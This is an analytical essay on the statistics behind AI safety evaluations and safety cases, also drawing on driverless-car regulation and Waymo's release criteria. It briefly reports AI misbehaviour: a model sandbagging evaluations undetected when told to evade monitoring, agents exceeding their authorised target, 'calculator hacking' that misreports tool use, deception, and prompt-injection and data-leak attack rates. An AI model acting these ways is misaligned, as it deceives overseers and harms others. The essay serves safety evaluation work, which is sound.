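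These odds concern how often a model does harm, which is a separate question from whether it can produce a particular harmful answer at all. One reproducible example is nearly enough to prove that it can, but no clean record of feasible length can rule it out, because a model that rarely produces the answer would probably have the same record.

### Tests that tell safe models from unsafe ones

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. Kaur argues that this is the wrong way to judge a test, because an attack that works on every model doesn't help anyone tell which models are dangerous.

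Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then shifts the odds by 9 to 1 towards the model being acceptable, because 90% of campaigns fail against acceptable models and only 10% against unsafe ones. It would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, all without a harmful response, to shift the odds as far if the unsafe model's harm rate were 0.1% and the acceptable model's were 0.05%. If a second team had the same success rate against unsafe models but succeeded against 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign would shift the odds by only 1.5 to 1. Even five failed campaigns by that team would be weaker evidence than one by the first.

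The success rates in this example are invented. Measuring the first rate requires models known to be unsafe, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could make the attackers seem better at telling unsafe models from acceptable ones than they are. The second rate is even harder to measure because it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable. Still, improving the attack may be the only practical way to test for a harm so rare that testers could not run enough prompts to find it.

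### Asking the same question again

Many evaluations save only one response to each prompt. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time will look safe in 95% of those evaluations. With three responses it will still look safe 86% of the time, but with 100 it will look safe only 0.6% of the time.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. In the main comparison, each model answered each prompt three times in one test and 100 times in another. Both tests ran the models at temperature zero, which is meant to remove most of the randomness from their answers. Every model answered fewer prompts without a failure in the longer test. Broadwater's shorter paper on the same four models, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language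 Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures in three responses.

In the short test, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978 on a standard benchmark scale from 0 to 1. In the long test, gpt-oss-20b failed in 7.8% of responses and Gemma in 19.5%. Most of gpt-oss-20b's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were replies that did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if they gave no dangerous help. If only harmful content counts as a failure, the rates drop to 1.3% for gpt-oss-20b and 5.4% for Gemma.

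Repeated sampling cannot explain the whole gap between the benchmark scores and these failure rates. Three responses per prompt estimate the same average failure rate as 100 do, but less precisely. If the long test used the benchmark's scoring, which deducts half a point for a missing refusal, gpt-oss-20b would score about 0.92 and Gemma about 0.88. The short test had 270 responses per model, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between these scores and the benchmark's. The short test probably combined or scored its responses in some other way, so the comparison exaggerates how many failures a benchmark misses by sampling too little.

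Repeated sampling shows how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of responses, on average, to a set of 100 prompts. The first always fails on one prompt and never on the others, while the second has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. With one response per prompt, both would average one failure. If users send each prompt 100 times, the first model will fail on only one prompt, but the second will fail at least once on about 63. A developer might fix the first model by blocking one kind of request, while the second needs a more general remedy.

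Lowering the temperature doesn't remove these occasional failures. In a preliminary test of Gemma, Broadwater found a failure rate of 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. For gpt-oss-20b in the main study, the rate fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8, so evaluators should test at the temperature the product will use.

A small failure rate can produce many harmful responses over many uses, but the total depends on how many requests resemble those in the test. At gpt-oss-20b's rate of 1.3%, 100,000 requests like those in the test would lead to about 1,260 harmful responses. If only one request in 1,000 were of that kind, and the model never failed on the others, 100,000 requests would lead to between one and two harmful responses.

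### Whole conversations

Testing single replies can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes sessions in which a filter approves every message but the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. For example, a user might ask several innocent-looking questions whose answers together amount to instructions for a crime. A judge that looks at each reply separately could record a perfect score, so the paper proposes scoring the whole session.

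Even a reliable limit on failures per turn gives only a weak guarantee over a long conversation. If each turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, the guaranteed chance that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is only 0.99^50, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes a method intended to give a tighter guarantee. The method groups similar points in conversations, then certifies turns within a group separately from moves between groups. It also tracks how the margin of safety changes during a conversation. In experiments on six models, measured safety was above the certified minimum, which is consistent with the guarantee.

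Testers can avoid multiplying limits by treating each conversation as one trial. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes one such method, C3LLM, presented at a 2026 conference. The method links prompts with related meanings in a graph and generates conversations by moving along the links. In the most hostile version, it chooses each prompt based on what has happened so far and steers towards a harmful request. A language model judges the replies, and the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives lower and upper bounds on the share of attacks that succeed.

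The lower bound can show that a model is dangerous. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound on risk was above 70% for cybercrime under one way of generating conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had lower risks, in Nova's case largely because built-in filters blocked many replies. The bounds apply only to conversations drawn from the graph, and a human attacker might find conversations outside it.

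### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An evaluation can contain useful information even when every response is harmless, because some prompts come closer to producing harm than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the chance that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, then uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

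Their method relies on a regularity in extreme values. If Q(n) is the risk that only one prompt in n exceeds, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by roughly the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10^−6 chance of causing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the chance will be about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

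They tested this on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save compute, they mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which understates the chance of harmful help in general. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

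A factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate, but a clean count gives no estimate of how risk grows with use. Jones and colleagues also found that total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small risks add up.

The test and the simulated deployment used prompts from the same source. The forecasts therefore account for more uses, but not for new kinds of users or for attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

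### Comparing forecasts with real use

OpenAI has since checked forecasts against what its models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the same judge counted them in real conversations with the new model.

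The table compares some of the results for GPT-5.4 with those for the model before it, GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 24.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
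| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Extremism is the clearest example of how a score of zero can mislead. On OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% for unsafe replies in this category. In real use, the rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted an increase but underestimated its size.

Across three releases, the simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It tended to beat that assumption when the rate changed a lot, which is when a forecast is most useful.

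The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

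A certifier would want a safety margin for such errors. Most forecasts were within a factor of five, so the certifier could require the forecast to be at most a fifth of the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 10 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would still have been certified for calculator hacking under that rule. The margin has to be set from the size of past errors, because confidence intervals based on the number of simulated replies don't account for this kind of error.

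The comparison with real use has limits too. OpenAI revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The same judge scored the simulated and real replies, so a harm it always missed would be absent from both sets of scores, and the forecast would look accurate. The data also exclude business customers and conversations with attached files.

Replaying real conversations makes the test harder to recognise. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. However, a simulation can still miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation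 of one million.

### What companies publish

A system card is the report a company publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In a preliminary review of nine system cards from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None of the cards reported how similar the results of related trials were, which a reader would need to adjust the bound for clustering.

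OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does better in some respects. It gives 95% confidence intervals for tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Half of those prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training. In another test, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a set budget, so the score reflects how risk accumulates over repeated attempts. OpenAI also warns that error rates on the card's difficult prompts do not represent ordinary use.

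Other results are harder to interpret. The card's overview reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, for more serious misbehaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of flags. If the two models were equally bad and received 15 flags in total, Astra would receive five or fewer by chance about 15% of the time. Chance would almost never produce a difference as large as 1,000 flags against 500.

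A model that resists a high percentage of attacks can also face substantial risk when attacks are repeated. Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attacks would be 88%. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, according to OpenAI. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12. OpenAI adds other safeguards to the released product, so these figures measure only one layer of protection.

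The launch announcement reports results from a test OpenAI based on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which its agents had attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is strong evidence of improvement on this test, but whether it is strong evidence of a low failure rate depends on the number of trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 14% after 20 clean trials and 0.3% after 1,000.

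Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The card also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI had instructed the model to do this, so the result does not show that Astra deliberately underperforms unprompted, but it weakens any argument that monitoring would have exposed a model faking a clean result.

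Anthropic reported that its test of whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 misleads users covered about 4,100 sessions. If a test of that size found no failures and the sessions were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.07%.

### Evaluations as advice to experts

One objection is that companies do not use evaluations as certificates. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* describes the results as "one part" of the company's decisions about safety. OpenAI also presents simulated deployment as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which experts attack the model. Specialists can notice a worrying pattern in the responses and ask for more tests without needing an upper confidence bound.

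This is a good defence of running the tests. Developers can use difficult prompts to find and fix a weakness, even if the prompts cannot predict how often users will encounter it. Kaur, too, thinks dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless would be a mistake.

But experts who combine several kinds of evidence still need to know how much weight to give each. If the question is whether a model's harm rate is 0.01% or half that, a clean result on AdvBench should move the odds by only about 3%, so an expert who was undecided before the test should remain almost as undecided. If the company then releases the model, it must be relying on something else, such as filters, monitoring or limits on who may use it. Outsiders can examine that reasoning only if the company publishes it.

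## How does a safety case justify the risk it accepts?

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for releasing a system so that others can check them. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a stated use and setting. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition for Waymo and notes that other industries often wrote such arguments only after a disaster. Britain, for example, began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people.

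### A small worked case

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "this car gives way to ambulances". Evidence is anything relevant to the claim, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The acceptance criterion is the amount of risk that counts as reasonable. A validation target is the figure a developer must reach in testing to show that the system meets the criterion.

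Suppose a city tolerates an average of one blocked ambulance a year from a fleet of driverless cars. The developer has fitted a siren detector, and the fleet will meet about 1,000 ambulances on call each year. To meet the criterion, the cars may fail beside at most 0.1% of them. The safety case might rest on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car fails beside at most 0.1% of ambulances | 2,995 staged encounters without a failure, at 95% confidence | Real ambulances approach in ways the testers never staged |
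| The fleet meets at most 1,000 ambulances a year | Dispatch records and the fleet's planned mileage | The fleet grows or starts serving a hospital |
| The judge would have noticed a failure | Testers planted 60 failures, and the judge caught them all | Real failures are subtler than the planted ones |
| The cars on the road run the software that was tested | Version logs | An update |

In the argument, 1,000 ambulances multiplied by a 0.1% failure rate gives one failure a year. The record of agreement supports only the claim about the car's failure rate, but the other claims can affect whether that record is enough. A judge that caught all 60 planted failures might still miss about 5% of real ones, so the developer would need about 3,150 clean encounters instead of 2,995. If the fleet doubled, it could exceed the city's limit even if the car and its record stayed the same.

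### Where the acceptance level comes from

The example assumes that one blocked ambulance a year is acceptable, but a certifier has to justify that figure. Besides comparing the consequences of the two mistakes directly, safety engineers commonly use four principles to do this.

The simplest way to justify a risk is to meet a fixed numerical target. Aviation, for example, limits each type of catastrophic system failure to a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failure per 10 million hours. They then divided that allowance among an assumed 100 ways in which an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically.

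British safety law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. A risk that was acceptable last year may therefore become unacceptable when someone invents a cheap precaution. Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally treats a yearly risk of death for a member of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

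A regulator can also require a new system to be no worse than the one it replaces, as French railways have long done. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving went further in 2017, asking that driverless cars cause less harm overall than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks.

These principles can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose human drivers in a city cause one death per 100 million miles, made up of 0.8 among people in vehicles and 0.2 among pedestrians. A driverless fleet would cause 0.4 deaths in each group over the same distance. The fleet would drive 100 million miles a year at an average of 25 miles an hour, for a total of 4 million hours. Fitting the whole fleet with an extra sensor would cost £200,000 a year and prevent 0.2 pedestrian deaths a year.

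| Principle | Is the fleet acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of one death per 10 million hours | No | It causes two |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Not without the sensor | The sensor costs £1 million per death prevented, and British road planners value preventing one at about £2 million |
| No worse than human drivers | Overall yes, for pedestrians no | Total deaths fall, but pedestrian deaths double |
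| Positive risk balance | Yes | It causes 20% fewer deaths |

Fitting the sensor would satisfy every principle except the fixed limit, because the fleet would still cause 1.5 deaths per 10 million hours. Human drivers cause 2.5, so enforcing the limit would keep the more dangerous drivers on the road. A fixed limit can also be too lenient. If human-driven buses on some route cause 0.5 deaths per 10 million hours, replacing them with driverless buses that cause 0.9 would meet the limit but make passengers less safe.

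### What the European and UN rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing them to market. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria and may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The legal standard is therefore a comparison with manual driving, and the fatality rate is only an example of how to meet it.

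That limit is stricter per mile at higher speeds. It allows 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles at 25 miles an hour, and 0.17 at 60. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's cars would take more than three and a half years to drive that long at their current weekly mileage.

The regulation also includes some pass/fail requirements. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The approval authority checks the rest of the manufacturer's argument through documents, audits, and targeted spot checks and tests. If these satisfy the authority, the regulation treats the remaining risk as acceptable, but the manufacturer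 stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two texts. Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide whether to put it into national law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case under Regulation No. 185, and that a designated assessor may review it under No. 26, depending on the country.

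Regulation No. 185, the binding text, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent governments a formal notice on July 30 that gives them six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

Neither UN text appears to set a fatality rate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft technical regulation by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes the adopted rules as a safety-assurance approach without fixed performance metrics. The co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service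 than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (*Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026).

The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", rather than to meet a set number. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it applies this standard. A manufacturer could model a reference driver and compare the system with it, or specify how such a driver behaves and check that the system does the same. The proposal treats neither approach as better. The choice of driver can greatly affect how much clean driving is needed, since a benchmark that excludes alcohol-related deaths requires about 70% more than one based on the average driver.

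In places, the drafters made the guidance less specific about how much testing is enough. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal from April on tests of the system's fallback response. The revised text asks manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they choose, but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for judging sample size. A companion proposal, on tests with human participants, encourages manufacturers to show the calculations behind their numbers.

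### Monitoring and withdrawal

A safety case that predicts future risk needs checking against what happens. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the UN rules require manufacturers to report critical events promptly, send any required follow-up within 30 days, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, cyberattacks, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the approved conditions. It must also be possible to shut down the driving system remotely and keep it off until someone restores its authorisation.

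Withdrawing a system's approval is different from shutting it down. UN vehicle regulations normally let the authority that granted an approval withdraw it if the vehicles no longer comply. Another country that finds non-compliant vehicles must alert that authority, and in serious cases can ban their sale and use until the manufacturer fixes the problem. Countries that use the technical regulation as a template rely on their own powers, such as recalls in the United States. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving withdrew permission for only that type of road.

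It is harder to decide how many failures should trigger a withdrawal of approval. A proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity, but it gives no figure. A certifier can calculate a trigger from the acceptance criterion. In the ambulance example, a fleet exactly at the limit averages one failure a year, with an 8% chance of three or more and a 2% chance of four or more. A fleet that fails five times as often has an 88% chance of three or more and a 73% chance of four or more. Withdrawing approval at the third failure in a year would therefore catch most very bad fleets, but would occasionally suspend an acceptable one.

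That rule still takes effect only after three ambulances have been blocked. Near misses could give earlier warning if they predict crashes well enough. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes European Commission research that tested simple warning signs on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision did so 83% of the time. Because crashes are so rare, most alarms based on either sign could still occur during harmless driving, so these signs are better for deciding what to investigate than when to withdraw an approval.

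### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Regulators largely leave the criteria to manufacturers, so most details of the decision stay inside companies. Waymo has published more about its process than most. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
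|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, with a risk target for each |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the explicit checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
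| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and needless slowing |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and rates of violations or of correct behaviour per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
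| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every reported bug, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve all risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, with the option to suspend some or all of it |

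The criteria cover several problems that a crash count misses. If a Waymo stopped on a freeway and caused other vehicles to crash, that would count under impeded progress even if nothing touched the Waymo. A success rate per stopped school bus would reveal a fault that violations per mile would hide. But several criteria measure whether staff have completed a process, which is weaker evidence about the car than a measured failure rate.

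Waymo has not published the targets that go with the criteria, so outsiders can see what it examines but not how good a result has to be. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and only then on minimum levels. Waymo's summary, *Safe to Deploy*, acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to establish that a system is ready.

Three groups at Waymo share the decision. An expert responsible for each method recommends targets and reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves the targets and makes the final decision on release. The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a disappointing result.

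Waymo considers a full numerical total unachievable at present, so the board does not combine the twelve results into one risk figure. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one poor result seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked releases. The board can also approve a version with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's total mileage, or assigning more of the miles to cities where the system has a proven record.

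A mileage cap limits harm even when the failure rate is uncertain. Waymo's record to March 2026 gives an upper bound of 0.035 serious crashes per million miles. If the true rate is no higher than that, a cap of 10 million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes below 0.4. A new version might be worse than that record, so the cap is most useful when combined with a gradual introduction.

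The process has also missed serious faults. Waymo had used such reviews for several years when its August 2025 software caused some cars to drive around stopped school buses. That failure shows that a release can pass a broad internal review and still contain a dangerous fault in a rare situation, though it doesn't show that the criteria are wrong.

### How AI companies state what they accept

Developers of advanced AI have borrowed the idea of a safety case, but they mostly describe the acceptable risk in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but gives no acceptable probability. A 1% yearly chance of 5,000 deaths means 50 expected deaths a year, while a 0.01% chance means one expected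 death every two years. The framework doesn't specify which of these risks, if either, OpenAI would accept.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is closer to Waymo's process, and it also leaves the acceptable level of risk to judgement. When a model reaches a capability the company considers critical, such as giving substantial help with cyberattacks, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

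Under Anthropic's policy, a forecast can take the place of a measured rate. The policy's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, a judgment it could not have made by counting past failures.

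In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that companies state how much risk is too much, use that figure to set capability limits that trigger stronger safeguards, and rely mainly on those limits in daily decisions. Estimates of catastrophic risk are too unreliable to base each release decision on, but a stated figure would at least give outsiders a way to challenge the limits.

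*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to putting a number on the risk. It considers an AI agent that might leak secret data from the company using it. A team of attackers builds versions of the agent that try to leak data in a test environment. The case depends on three claims: that the attackers drew out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the test. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the agent's chance of success would be at most about 1% per attempt. The company would still have to decide how many attempts to expect and how many leaks it could tolerate.

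In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, showing how a company can enforce a standard without publishing a number. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

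The public explanation named the kind of failure but included neither the failure rate nor the limit. OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is good evidence that its standards can constrain it. But an outsider can't tell whether the model missed the standard narrowly or badly, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, had to meet the same standard. Publishing the number of trials and failures, along with the limit, would have answered both questions without revealing how to misuse the model.

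### Objections and replies

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who studies driverless cars, objects that a good average can hide a transfer of risk to particular groups. In the example above, the fleet prevents deaths in cars but doubles deaths among pedestrians, who gain nothing from the ride. A safety case can respond by setting a separate limit for each group, and Waymo's criterion on vulnerable road users is a step towards that. Waymo also reports a reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, which suggests that its cars have not shifted injuries onto pedestrians in general.

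Separate limits need much more evidence, though. In the example, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its total death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, but 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show the same for pedestrians. Injuries and close calls can supply evidence sooner. Smaller groups, such as children leaving school buses, may need their own tests because harm to them would hardly affect even the pedestrian figures.

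A related complaint is that requiring systems to be "no worse than now" makes today's death toll the goal. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the EU to set the acceptance criteria above the current level of safety and to use recent accident data for the area and service in question. It warned that old national averages could make a driverless parking service look acceptable even if it lowered safety. The EU's definition already requires a comparison with similar services, which partly addresses this concern if authorities enforce it. The demand for better-than-human performance is harder to judge, because rejecting a system that is only slightly safer than people also allows deaths that the system would have prevented.

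Developers also choose many of the criteria they are judged by. They have an incentive to pick favourable ones, and the choice can matter more than the test. For example, two defensible benchmarks for injury crashes in San Francisco differ about fivefold. Defenders of this practice reply that developers know their systems best, and that a number fixed in law could soon be out of date or suit only one design. Regulators can also reject a weak argument or demand more tests.

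That reply depends on how independent the reviewer is. The 2023 Waymo paper acknowledges that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and there is another independent reviewer, but all of them work inside the company. An outside authority with access to the targets and the raw failure counts would be a stronger check than a second internal team.

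The most serious difficulty is that nobody can reliably measure confidence in a whole argument. If we have 95% confidence in each of the four claims in the ambulance case, we can be at least 80% confident that all four are true, but only if someone can justify the 95% for claims that no test measured. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) found that published methods for calculating overall confidence can produce implausible results.

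A small doubt about a safety argument can matter more than a strong test result. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it is sound, the system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, but if it is unsound, the system might always fail. The worst-case chance of failure on the next use is then 1% + 99% × 0.01%, or about 1.01%. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the argument, so a longer test of the same kind would barely lower it.

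This worst case is often too pessimistic, because testing would probably have exposed a system that always failed. The worst case is still possible if the tests shared a flaw, such as a judge that could not recognise failures. The practical response is to look for that flaw, by planting failures or asking an outside team to attack the argument, and to restrict early use to limit the harm if the argument is wrong.
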